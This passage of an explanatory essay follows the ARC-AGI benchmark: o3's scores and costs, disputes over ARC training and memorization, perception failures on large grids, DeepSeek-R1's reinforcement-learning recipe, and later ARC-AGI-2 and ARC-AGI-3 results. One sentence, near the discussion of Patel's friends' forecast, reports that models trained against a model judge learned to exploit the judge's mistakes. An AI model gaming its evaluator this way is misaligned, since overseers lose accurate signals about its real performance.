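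| o3 preview | Semi-private | 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 | 87.5% |
| o3 preview | Public | 6 | 278,000 | $22 | 82.8% |
| o3 preview | Public | 1,024 | 24 million | $1,900 | 91.5% |

The public set in the table is the 400-puzzle evaluation set, on which internet workers with two guesses averaged 60.2%. The o3 preview scored well above that, even in its cheaper mode.

The scores rose in several steps. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* includes a list by Mike Knoop that puts o1 at its high setting at 32%, slightly below ARC Prize's later figure, and o1 Pro, a version of o1 that does more computing per question, at about 50%. So o3's score was a big jump from o1 Pro's, but a smaller one than from GPT-4o's 5%.

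### Six samples and 1,024

A sample is one complete attempt at a puzzle. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Melanie Mitchell explains her understanding of the procedure: o3 received the same prompt several times, and the answer that came up most often won. The two semi-private runs differed in the number of attempts, and hardly at all in their length:

```
33.5 million tokens ÷ (100 puzzles × 6 samples)      ≈ 56,000 tokens per sample
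5.7 billion tokens  ÷ (100 puzzles × 1,024 samples)  ≈ 56,000 tokens per sample
```

At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, each sample is as long as a short novel. The public runs used fewer tokens per sample, about 46,000 in the cheaper mode and 23,000 in the more expensive one.

According to ARC Prize, the higher-compute mode used about 172 times as much computing as the other. This raised the score on the semi-private set by 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points per doubling. Ryan Greenblatt's GPT-4o system had gained about three points per doubling, though it started from much lower scores, where there was more room to improve. The extra computing in the higher-compute mode looks more useful if we count failures, which fell by nearly half, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

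More samples can help because the most common answer wins the vote. Suppose o3 finds the right answer to some puzzle in 30% of its attempts, and its wrong answers are all different. Two right answers are enough to win. Six samples will include at least two right answers 58% of the time, but 1,024 samples will include about 300, so the right answer is almost certain to win. If one particular wrong answer is more common than the right one, however, extra samples make that wrong answer more likely to win.

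If o3 chose its answers this way, most of the 11.8 points came from puzzles it could already solve some of the time. OpenAI hasn't published the method, and Chollet suspected that o3 also searched among partial chains of thought.

It's harder to say why o3 did so much better than o1. Even with six samples, o3 used about 15 times as many tokens per puzzle as o1 at its high setting. Going from the low to the medium setting nearly doubled o1's tokens and added 10.5 points, while going from medium to high added only four. If o1 had kept gaining at the medium-to-high rate, it would have reached about 56% with o3's six-sample budget. This very rough estimate, based on two scores, suggests that extra computing explains some of the improvement but probably not all of it.

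### Why the published costs changed

OpenAI never sold the o3 preview, so ARC Prize estimated its cost from the number of tokens it used and the prices of other models. The token counts have stayed the same, but the price used in the estimate has changed twice.

In December 2024, ARC Prize gave the cost of the six-sample run on the 400 public puzzles as $6,677, or $60 per million tokens. At that price, the six-sample run on the semi-private puzzles cost about $20 per puzzle, and the expensive mode cost about $3,400. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to o1 Pro's price, which was ten times higher. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that the estimate for the expensive mode had risen from about $3,000 per puzzle to perhaps $30,000. At the new price, even the six-sample run would have cost about $20,000 for 100 puzzles, twice the leaderboard's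 limit.

In December 2025, ARC Prize changed the price again, this time to o3-pro's $80 per million tokens. The o3 costs in the table above use this price. ARC Prize's own table still lists $66,772 for the six-sample public run, but that is ten times the original figure and seems to be left over from the March revision. At $80 per million, the run's 111 million tokens would cost $8,880.

For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. In December 2025, Willison quoted an ARC Prize statement that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, about 1/390 of what the o3 preview had cost per puzzle when it scored 87.5%.

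### Did training on ARC taint the score?

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 puzzles. ARC Prize later wrote of 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", but its original note and Mitchell's account both specify the training set. An OpenAI employee said that these puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training material and that the company had done no extra training for ARC at the end. ARC Prize labeled the model "tuned" and acknowledged that it hadn't tested a version without the ARC training, so it didn't know how much that training had helped.

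In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, complained that the announcement had misled people, because viewers could easily think that o3 had seen only the few demonstrations in each puzzle, as a person would. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had added to the confusion by saying the company hadn't targeted the test. Marcus said that the most important experiment, running the model without the ARC training, was missing, and that Chollet had publicly agreed it would have been the best one to run.

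*ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a stronger objection. It argues that AI can't replace most human workers because it can't learn new tasks from a little data, which is also why it does badly on ARC. On this view, training a model on ARC puzzles defeats the purpose of the test. o3's high score shows that it can do ARC after such training, but is much weaker evidence of how it would do on the next unfamiliar task.

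The usual reply is that Chollet published the training set for people to train on, while the test puzzles were hidden and each had its own rule. A stored solution to one of the 300 practice puzzles would rarely solve a test puzzle. The leading contest entries had also trained on ARC.

This answers the charge of cheating well, but it doesn't make o3's score comparable with those of GPT-4o or Claude, which ARC Prize treated as general models with no special preparation. A model could learn from three hundred puzzles which kinds of rules Chollet likes and how to handle the grids, even if none of the rules came up again.

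OpenAI could also have kept the semi-private puzzles from the earlier tests of GPT-4o and o1-preview, though there is no evidence that it did, and the prompts wouldn't have included the answers. The o3 preview scored lower on the semi-private set than on the public one, by 7.1 points with six samples and 4 points with 1,024. With only 100 semi-private puzzles, gaps of that size could be due to chance.

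### The o3 that OpenAI released

The o3 model that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 differed from the one ARC Prize had tested in December 2024. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences that OpenAI confirmed. The released model could take images as well as text, had less computing power available for each answer, and was tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC, though its training data probably included some of the public puzzles from the web.

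This version of o3 scored 41% on the semi-private set at its low setting and 53% at medium. The medium score counts seven puzzles as wrong because o3 returned no answer. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left that result off the leaderboard because the answers o3 returned first were more often correct, so the missing puzzles were probably harder.

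By June, ARC Prize had a complete result. Its *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* reports that o3 at its high setting scored 60.8% for $0.50 per puzzle. The more expensive o3-pro did no better, scoring 59.3% for $4.16.

These scores are the closest available substitute for the missing experiment. The released o3, which wasn't directly trained on ARC, beat Jeremy Berman's 53.6%, the best semi-private score before December 2024, and cost far less per puzzle than his system. A reasoning model clearly didn't need heavy preparation for ARC to do much better than GPT-4o's 5%.

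But we can't tell from the results how much the ARC training helped the preview. Its six-sample score was 15 points higher, and the training could account for all of that or very little, because the preview was a different model and also had six attempts to vote on. ARC Prize confirmed in June that OpenAI had told it to set the number of samples separately from the amount of reasoning.

DeepSeek's models give some independent evidence about the effect of reasoning training, and the company published much more about its methods than OpenAI did. R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone and had no human examples of reasoning to imitate, scored 14% on ARC. R1, which also learned from such examples, scored 15.8%. Both scored far below o3 but clearly above GPT-4o, and ARC Prize listed both as using no search.

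### What o3 got wrong

The o3 preview solved 366 of the 400 public puzzles with 1,024 samples per puzzle. ARC Prize described the puzzles o3 missed as straightforward for people. In one that ARC Prize published, the solver has to draw lines between single blue squares and color in blue any rectangle that a line crosses.

Much weaker systems could solve some of these puzzles. *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (2025) tried a range of other models and methods on puzzles that o3 had missed, and BARC, the Cornell group's system, solved one in 110 seconds.

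Mikel Bober-Irizar, an AI researcher who writes as anokas, noticed that many of the failures involved large grids. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, Bober-Irizar sorted the public puzzles by the total number of cells in their demonstrations. Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles but struggled with those over 512 cells. The limit for o3 was perhaps 4,096. Most of the puzzles have around 1,000 cells, so a model that becomes able to handle puzzles of that size can suddenly solve a large part of the test, even if it has become only a little better at finding rules.

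Bober-Irizar checked whether bigger puzzles had harder rules by looking at the scores that LeGris and colleagues had collected from people. Grid size made little difference to those scores. The o3 preview did better than the average person on small puzzles and worse on the largest.

Large grids are difficult for language models in particular because the models receive each grid as text, one row after another, so two cells that touch vertically can be about 60 tokens apart. They also have to write the answer as text, using up to 1,800 tokens without a mistake. In several of its failures, o3 seemed to have the right idea but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size.

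Bober-Irizar then enlarged puzzles without changing their basic rules, by doubling every row and column. Here is what this does to the first input grid of the falling-cells puzzle:

```
0 3 0         0 0 3 3 0 0
0 0 0    →    0 0 3 3 0 0
0 0 5         0 0 0 0 0 0
              0 0 0 0 0 0
              0 0 0 0 5 5
              0 0 0 0 5 5
```

The small reasoning model o1-mini solved only 8 of 39 enlarged puzzles after getting all the originals right on the first try, though a person would hardly find the enlarged versions harder. Some of that drop would have happened even at the original size, because o1-mini doesn't always solve the same puzzle twice. When Bober-Irizar retested 57 puzzles that ARC Prize had recorded as solved, o1-mini solved 39. At that rate, it would have solved about 27 of the 39 again, so inconsistency alone can't explain a score of 8.

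This supports Patel's suggestion that the models were having trouble with the grids. Chollet's reply that LLMs could evidently read the format seems right for small grids, but it doesn't show that the models could read large ones. We can't tell from the enlarged puzzles whether o1-mini misread the grid, lost track while working on it, or made a mistake writing out the answer. All three are different from being unable to find the rule, which o1-mini had just found in the smaller version.

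Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about models that take images as well as text. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, they attributed much of the gap between people and models on ARC-style puzzles to perception errors. If they and Bober-Irizar are right, GPT-4o's 5% understated its ability to work out rules, and the jump to 75.7% overstated how much that ability had grown. Bober-Irizar also asked whether the test or the models were to blame, since we might expect a general intelligence to cope with a bigger grid.

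## Whose position did the o3 result support?

In the June 2024 interview, Chollet and Knoop made several forecasts about ARC, and Patel passed on one from his friends. o3's results tested these forecasts within six months. The times below come from Patel's transcript.

| Speaker | Time | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet | 2:02 | He was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would reach 80% on ARC within a year |
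| Chollet | 2:59 | He would change his mind about LLMs if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the fly to truly new tasks |
| Chollet | 38:43 | A score of 80% would "quite possibly" mean that AI was on track for AGI, if the training hadn't tried to anticipate the test |
| Patel's friends | 54:18 | Rewarding a model for reasoning that ends in correct answers was fairly straightforward, and someone would do it within a couple of years |
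| Chollet | 55:37 | Deliberate reasoning was "the hard part" |
| Knoop | 1:08:47 | ARC would take years to solve |

(Chollet also predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years, which an ARC score can't test.)

Some of these statements can be judged from the scores alone. Others depend on how o3 works, which OpenAI has never fully explained.

### Knoop's forecast and Chollet's conditions

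Knoop was explaining the prize when he said that ARC would take years to solve. Winning the prize meant reaching 85% with a public program on limited hardware, and nobody did that. The best contest entry of 2024 scored 55.5%. The next year's contest used harder puzzles, and its top entry scored 24%, according to ARC Prize. But if "solve" means any system reaching 85% at any price, Knoop was wrong, because the o3 preview scored 87.5% six months later.

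Knoop had also said that the longer ARC remained unbeaten, the stronger the case that progress had stalled and that new ideas were needed. By the same reasoning, o3's quick success weakened that case.

Near the end of the interview, Patel asked whether success with the biggest models would change his guests' views on AGI. Neither answered directly. Knoop talked about the prize money and Chollet about the importance of publishing results. Knoop did say that a closed model scoring above 50% would "probably update us", but he was referring to allowing contestants more computing.

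Chollet was more specific about training. He first asked for an LLM trained only on core knowledge. When Patel objected, Chollet asked only that the training not explicitly try to anticipate the test set. He objected to training on millions of generated puzzles but agreed that some practice on ARC-like puzzles was legitimate.

By that standard, o3's use of 300 public training puzzles looks acceptable, though OpenAI gave few details. So o3 probably met Chollet's condition for being "quite possibly" on track. In December he wrote that o3 wasn't AGI, which is consistent with his telling Patel that solving ARC would be a huge milestone but not necessarily AGI. In a statement of 6 January 2025, quoted by Willison, he said that passing ARC shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but reveals little about how close a system is to human intelligence. That is harder to reconcile with the interview. A system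 can be on the right track and still have a long way to go, but his "quite possibly, yes" in June would have led listeners to expect a pass to mean more.

Chollet did change his mind about whether AI could adapt to new tasks. Although he could have dismissed o3's score because of its ARC training or its cost, he wrote in ARC Prize's announcement that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, and called this "a genuine breakthrough". In June he had also asked for systems that learn new skills *efficiently*, which o3 did not do. It used 57 million tokens per puzzle in its expensive mode.

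### Chollet's explanation

In September 2024, ARC Prize had been much less impressed by o1-preview. It described the model as a move from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning" that still relied on fitting a curve to data. It expected models like o1 to do well on problems that call for familiar reasoning and to struggle with those that need new reasoning. But it thought writing out intermediate steps could help a model combine things it had learned.

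In December, Chollet wrote that LLMs had long been unable to combine their knowledge into new programs, and that "the o series of models fixes that". The o series includes o1. OpenAI had published little about its methods in the meantime, so the new scores probably did more to change his view than any new information about them.

In the terms Chollet had used with Patel, o3 had moved from program fetching to program synthesis. He thought it did this in words, writing each chain of thought as a program and then following it.

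Chollet said he was speculating about how o3 worked. He guessed that it searched for a good chain of thought, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero looks ahead through possible moves in chess. In the falling-cells puzzle, one branch might begin with "every color moves to the bottom row" and another with "every color falls until something stops it". A second model, the evaluator, would score unfinished branches to determine which to continue.

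If Chollet was right about how o3 worked, it was close to the guided program search he had recommended in June. He pointed out two differences. A computer can run a program written in code and check the result, but a program in ordinary language needs another model to evaluate it, and that model may be wrong when the task is unfamiliar. He also thought o3 depended on examples of reasoning that human experts had written or labeled, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing against itself.

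The first difference matters less on ARC than on most problems because the prompt includes the correct outputs for the demonstrations. A model can apply its rule to a demonstration input, write out the grid and compare it with the correct one. This does test the rule, though more slowly and less reliably than running code would.

### The simpler explanation

OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described o3 differently. He said that the o-series models were still "just" LLMs with a lot of reinforcement learning, and that o3 did so much better than o1 because it had more of this training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*.

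Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, had reached a similar view of o1 two weeks before the o3 announcement. His post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) explains how o1 could work without any search while it answers, the opposite of what he had previously believed.

Three procedures are easy to confuse here:

| Procedure | What happens during the test |
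|---|---|
| Single chain | The model writes one long line of reasoning, in which it may drop an idea and try another |
| Voting | The model writes many separate chains, and software picks the most common answer |
| Tree search | Software keeps several unfinished chains, an evaluator scores them, and the model continues the best ones |

Chollet's account requires tree search, but Lambert thought that o1 wrote a single chain of thought and that o3's ARC scores came from voting among many such chains.

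OpenAI had published a graph in which o1's accuracy rose with the computing it used per answer, which seemed to imply that the model was running a search. Lambert suggested that such a graph could also be produced without a search, by collecting many answers, grouping them by length and calculating each group's accuracy. This works only if the groups contain similar questions. When ARC Prize tested the released o3 in 2025, the model's longer answers were more often wrong, probably because harder puzzles take longer.

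After the o3 announcement, Lambert argued in Interconnects that search wasn't needed to explain the token counts either. Tens of millions of tokens per puzzle is far too many for one chain, but plausible if they are spread across 1,024 chains. The samples averaged about 56,000 tokens in both semi-private runs (though not in the public ones), as we would expect if the expensive mode only made more independent attempts. Lambert also noted that o3 came only three months after o1, so the simplest explanation was that it used the same method on a larger scale, perhaps with a bigger base model.

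The time listed in ARC Prize's table for the six-sample run, 1.3 minutes per puzzle, fits less well. Even if all six chains ran in parallel, the model would have had to generate each one at about 700 tokens per second, much faster than large models usually ran at the time. Each sample may therefore have involved some parallel work. But ARC Prize may instead have averaged the time over puzzles that it ran simultaneously, in which case we can't infer anything about the method from it.

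The best evidence from OpenAI is about programming contests. Its 2025 paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* compares o3 with o1-ioi, a version of o1 prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Engineers built a system to select o1-ioi's submissions. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, and software grouped them by how they behaved on test inputs and ranked them, partly with a learned scoring function. With the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points, compared with the 156 it would have scored if submissions had been chosen at random.

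OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3. For each problem, the model wrote about a thousand programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing to generate. They scored 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. In its chains of thought, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program and used it to check a faster one. It developed this strategy during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's engineers hadn't programmed it.

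So o3 could do very well at programming without an evaluator to guide it. OpenAI may have used another procedure for ARC, and the learned scoring function in o1-ioi shows that Chollet's guess was reasonable. But nobody outside OpenAI has produced direct evidence that o3 used tree search, and the company's researchers consistently described something simpler.

*Beating ARC the hard way* (2024), a blog post by an OpenAI employee who didn't work on the o series, makes the two explanations look more alike. It describes o3 proposing a solution to an ARC puzzle, testing it in its own reasoning and repeating this until something works. Sometimes the model considers giving up and guessing. This process is a search in the ordinary sense, even if it happens within a single chain of thought.

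Whose position the o3 result supports depends on where the search came from. Chollet had expected that people would have to design the search and build it around a neural network. If McAleese and Lambert are right, the network learned to search because searching led to more correct answers. A reader of Lambert's post suggested a third possibility, that OpenAI ran a tree search during training and taught the model to reproduce the results as a single chain. Engineers would then deserve more of the credit, even though no separate search would be running when the model answered.

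### DeepSeek-R1 as a test

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how they were trained, so we can see what reinforcement learning does without an external search procedure.

The recipe for R1-Zero is short:

1. Start with DeepSeek-V3-Base, an LLM pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.
2. Give it a problem in math, programming or logic whose answer software can check. Have it write 16 solutions, each with its reasoning first and its answer last.
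3. Score each solution by fixed rules, with points for a correct answer and for following the format. No other model judges the reasoning.
4. Compare each score with the group's average. Adjust the weights to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on this quantity:

```
advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation
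```

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, then, leaving aside the points for format, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training strongly reinforces rare correct answers. If all 16 answers are wrong, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The method therefore works only if the base model already succeeds some of the time. At the start of training, DeepSeek's model solved 15.6% of the problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. By the end it solved 77.9%, or 86.7% with voting. Its solutions grew much longer, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. It also began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this behavior during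 the reinforcement learning.

Training took 10,400 steps with 32 problems each and produced about 5.3 million attempted solutions. By Chollet's definition this is not very efficient learning, but the process is simple and closely matches what Patel's friends had described, which was to reward reasoning that turns out to be correct.

R1-Zero's reasoning was sometimes hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added several training stages for R1. It first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. Next, it trained the model on selected solutions mixed with other material. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods, puts the total for this stage at about 800,000 samples. A second round of reinforcement learning followed, partly to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

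On ARC, according to ARC Prize, R1-Zero used about 11,000 tokens per puzzle to score 14%, and R1 used about 6,000 to score 15.8%.

These scores count against one of the limits Chollet had described a month earlier. He thought models like o3 relied on reasoning that people had written or labeled. R1-Zero had no such examples in its reinforcement learning stage, yet it did about as well as R1. The gap of 1.8 points on 100 puzzles could easily be due to chance. Knoop, who wrote ARC Prize's analysis, concluded that labeled examples weren't necessary in fields where software can check the answers. He expected that a larger model trained like R1-Zero could beat the original ARC.

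DeepSeek acknowledges, though, that R1-Zero's base model had already seen a great deal of written reasoning in pre-training, and that some of the web pages in the pre-training data contained answers by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek thinks this is why the base model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. That agrees with what Patel's friends said about pre-training.

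The DeepSeek models are less useful for deciding how o3 worked. They show that reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with no search during the test, can produce ARC scores well above GPT-4o's 5%. (GPT-4o is a different model from DeepSeek's base, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the training.) But their 15% is far below o3's 75.7%. ARC Prize's analysis labeled R1 and o1 "no search" and o3 "search + sampling", but the o3 label was ARC Prize's own guess, so it isn't evidence that search explains the gap. The o3 preview also had training on ARC puzzles, far more tokens per attempt, more reinforcement learning than o1 and possibly a larger base model.

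The released version of o3, which had no direct training on ARC, is slightly better evidence. ARC Prize wrote that models with a single chain of thought usually stopped at around 30%, that longer chains or a bigger base model couldn't easily explain o3's 53%, and that any explanation was still speculative. But the model later scored 60.8% at only $0.50 per puzzle, which makes a search through thousands of branches unlikely. A huge search might have helped the preview get from the 60s to the 80s, but it probably didn't take OpenAI's models from 5% to 60%.

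### Is o3 still an LLM?

Chollet's first forecast was about what "an LLM" would do, so its accuracy depends partly on whether o3 is one. McAleese said it was. Willison wasn't sure that o3 "even qualifies as an LLM any more", because it was doing more than predicting the next token.

Part of this disagreement is factual, and OpenAI could settle it by publishing its method. If a separate evaluator chose among unfinished chains of thought, o3 was a system with an LLM inside it, like Greenblatt's, which used programs and a vote. Otherwise, o3 was a single network that produced one token after another, as GPT-4o does, but with different training.

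Given those facts, the remaining question is what "LLM" means. Nobody in the interview reserved the term for models that have only learned to predict text. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus had both been trained further after pre-training, including with reinforcement learning based on human ratings, and Patel mentioned on air how much work had gone into that stage. Chollet called such models LLMs throughout, and the result he said he would like to see was from "an LLM-type model". It would be odd for a model to stop being an LLM because it had more reinforcement learning, or because the reward came from correct answers instead of human ratings.

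Chollet did have a reason to distinguish o3 from earlier LLMs. He had objected that LLMs stayed frozen and answered without adapting to the task. A model that reasons for 56,000 tokens differs in this respect, even if its weights stay frozen too. Each token it writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so it can record a failed idea and use that information later. But this is a difference in how the model works on a problem, and o3 can still be called an LLM.

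Patel had imagined that somebody might solve ARC either with a new kind of algorithm that used explicit program synthesis or with something "hacky" but valid that used existing models. The o3 preview doesn't fit either description very well. If OpenAI's researchers are right, it was an existing kind of model that had learned to use its own output better.

### Judging the remaining claims

**Chollet doubted that an LLM would reach 80% within a year.** If o3 counts as an LLM and cost doesn't matter, this forecast was wrong, because o3 reached 80% six months before the year was up. The forecast holds if we count only results within the leaderboard's spending limit, where the o3 preview scored 75.7%, or only the publicly available o3, which had reached 60.8% by June 2025. Chollet mentioned neither restriction when he answered Patel. But he had said only that he was skeptical, and he added that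 it might happen.

**Pre-training alone would not be enough.** Chollet was right about this, and o3 is good evidence for it, since years of larger base models had raised the ARC score only to 5%. Patel's friends had said the same thing, so the result doesn't favor Chollet over them, but it does count against Patel's own claim that bigger pre-trained models would learn to generalize efficiently. Patel had also suggested that models trained on images would do much better on ARC, but the o3 preview worked only with text, so that can't be why it succeeded.

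**Going beyond local generalization requires a different type of model.** Chollet told Patel that an LLM could never generalize broadly because it was a big curve. In December he wrote that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything". That isn't true of R1-Zero, which has the same architecture as its base model, because reinforcement learning changed only the weights. If o3 is similar, a curve that takes its own written reasoning as input can solve most of a test that Chollet designed to measure broad generalization. He could still say that the written reasoning functions as a program, and that he was right that one was needed. But his argument about what a curve can't do is badly weakened.

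Patel's friends did better than Chollet on whether reasoning would be hard to add. Chollet called the missing part "unobvious", although Patel had just described it to him. Patel's friends had named the method, and OpenAI released o1-preview only three months after the interview. DeepSeek then got results close to o1's with a four-step recipe.

A short recipe can still be hard to discover, and the friends' optimism depended on years of expensive pre-training by other people. Lambert quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that his team scaled models up because the models weren't smart enough for reinforcement learning from human ratings. That supports the friends' view that the extra training would be fairly easy once the large model existed.

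o3 did not fulfill another part of their forecast. They wanted a model to talk through what it reads and then store what it learned in its weights. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, o3 kept nothing from one puzzle to the next. DeepSeek also warns that its method needs a reliable way to check answers, which is hard to build for tasks such as writing. When another model judged the answers, long training tended to produce answers that exploited the judge's mistakes. Chollet may therefore still be right that reasoning is hard to add where nobody can easily check the result.

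## Did harder versions of ARC restore the gap between people and models?

After o3 scored 87.5% on the original ARC, ARC Prize released two harder tests, ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 a year later. Each reopened a wide gap between people and models, but these gaps closed much sooner than the original one, which had lasted five years. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 passed 90% about 20 months after its release. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in just over five months, though only with some help from the software around it.

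### Longer puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same colored grids as the original and still gives the test-taker a few demonstrations and two attempts, but its puzzles take more steps. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the third version, solvers may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. The falling-cells puzzle would be more like ARC-AGI-2 if one corner of the grid held a key, say a 3 next to a 7, and the solver had to drop the cells, stack them and then turn every 3 into a 7. People take about 30 seconds to solve an original puzzle and about 300 to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

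ARC Prize tested the new puzzles on more than 400 people with no special training. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved. It therefore says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2. That figure describes the whole group, and a typical member would have scored lower, so comparing a model with it means comparing the model with whoever did best on each puzzle. On the original ARC, too, the workers together solved nearly every public puzzle, but their average score was much lower.

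### From 24% to 91%

The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2 and drew 1,455 teams. The winner, NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, used a model with four billion parameters, many generated puzzles and test-time training. The table compares its result with those ARC Prize (2025) reported for the best commercial models in December 2025, and with that of the 2026 contest winner.

| System | Date | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
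|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, contest winner | Late 2025 | Private | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | December 2025 | Semi-private | 54% | $31 |
| Fields Model, contest winner | December 2026 | Private | 91.25% | about $0.42 at most |

Poetiq's software makes the model check and revise its answer repeatedly, which ARC Prize calls a refinement loop. This added 23 points to Gemini's score at 38 times the cost. Reasoning models can run a similar loop inside their own chains of thought, which vary widely in length. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of the original ARC puzzles with 96 tokens of reasoning, while a higher-effort version, Gemini 3 Deep Think, used 138,000 on it.

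At the end of 2025, ARC Prize concluded from results like these that getting high scores on this kind of puzzle had become mainly an engineering problem. It thought that getting them cheaply would take new scientific ideas.

The next contest ended a year later, and ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, and that three other teams also passed 85%. Their programs ran offline and are open source. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that Chen won the Grand Prize, which no team had won before.

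The last cost in the table comes from the contest's rules, which allow entrants $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. Chen's program therefore scored far higher than the best commercial system of a year earlier at perhaps a seventieth of the running cost. Either it contains the new ideas that ARC Prize was waiting for, or the cost problem was also an engineering problem. But the budget covers only the test, and a team can spend much more beforehand on generating puzzles and training a model.

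Knoop said on the podcast that ARC would take years to solve, and winning the prize took almost two and a half years.

### Knowledge-dependent overfitting

As scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose, ARC Prize revived the argument about memorization in a new form. Keeping test puzzles secret prevents a model from reciting the answers. But in its technical report on the 2025 contest, ARC Prize argued that a reasoning model can still overfit if the hidden puzzles are very similar to the public ones and the model has trained on a lot of related material. ARC Prize calls this knowledge-dependent overfitting.

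*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could bring it about, deliberately or not:

1. Ask a model to invent puzzles like the public ones.
2. Have the model solve them, and use software to check the solutions.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
4. Repeat this until the model has practiced on millions of puzzles.

After that, few hidden puzzles would have rules very different from those in training, and the model would have little left to work out during the test. Chollet had warned Patel about this, saying that with enough scale you can always cheat.

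ARC Prize's evidence comes from its test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of digits and didn't mention ARC or colors, but the model wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC uses those colors for 3 and 6. Nothing about the digit 6 suggests magenta, so the model must have learned the convention in training and recognized the format.

This is good evidence that the model knew ARC, but weak evidence about why it scored well, because knowing that 6 is magenta doesn't help find a puzzle's rule. The puzzles have been on the web since 2019, along with many papers and posts about them, so a model trained on the web would probably learn the colors even if its developers had never thought about ARC. ARC Prize says it can't determine how much the overfitting helps or whether anyone intended it.

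Training on text about ARC is clearly not enough to do well on it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newest base models, which have only been pre-trained, still did poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026, although they were presumably trained on much the same web pages as reasoning models. The reasoning training that follows pre-training makes the difference. But any practice on generated puzzles would also happen at that stage, which makes the matter hard to settle.

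The overfitting argument changes the claim of memorization from having stored the answers to having practiced on similar puzzles. In 2024, a hidden test set could refute the first claim. The second is a matter of degree, and outsiders can't check it without knowing what the model trained on. Chollet's suggestion that Gemini 1.5 had found a template for translating Kalamang had the same weakness. ARC Prize's solution was to stop making the hidden tasks resemble the public ones.

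### Networks that start from nothing

Some systems can't have learned about ARC from the internet because they start with random weights and never see any text. The most extreme case is CompressARC, which trains a new network of only 76,000 parameters on each puzzle and uses no other data. Training takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

The Tiny Recursive Model keeps a draft answer and a separate set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats the whole process up to 16 times.

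Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half. It learned from the public training puzzles and the demonstrations in the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It also learned a separate label for each puzzle, which let it use what the puzzles had in common without mixing up their rules.

| System | Parameters | Original ARC | ARC-AGI-2 |
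|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | – | 44% | 7% |

GPT-4o was trained on a large part of the internet and scored 5% on the original ARC, so a lack of general knowledge can't explain its low score. These small networks adapt their weights to the puzzles they are tested on, and Chollet had told Patel that this kind of adaptation was what language models lacked.

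But their results also make ARC look less like a test of general intelligence. A network that can only do ARC puzzles can get 45% of the original ones right. These networks also have some prior knowledge, because their designers built them for ARC's grids.

All three scores were at least four-fifths lower on ARC-AGI-2. Larger networks have since recovered some of the loss. According to Faisal, a 76-million-parameter network, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard in the 2026 contest.

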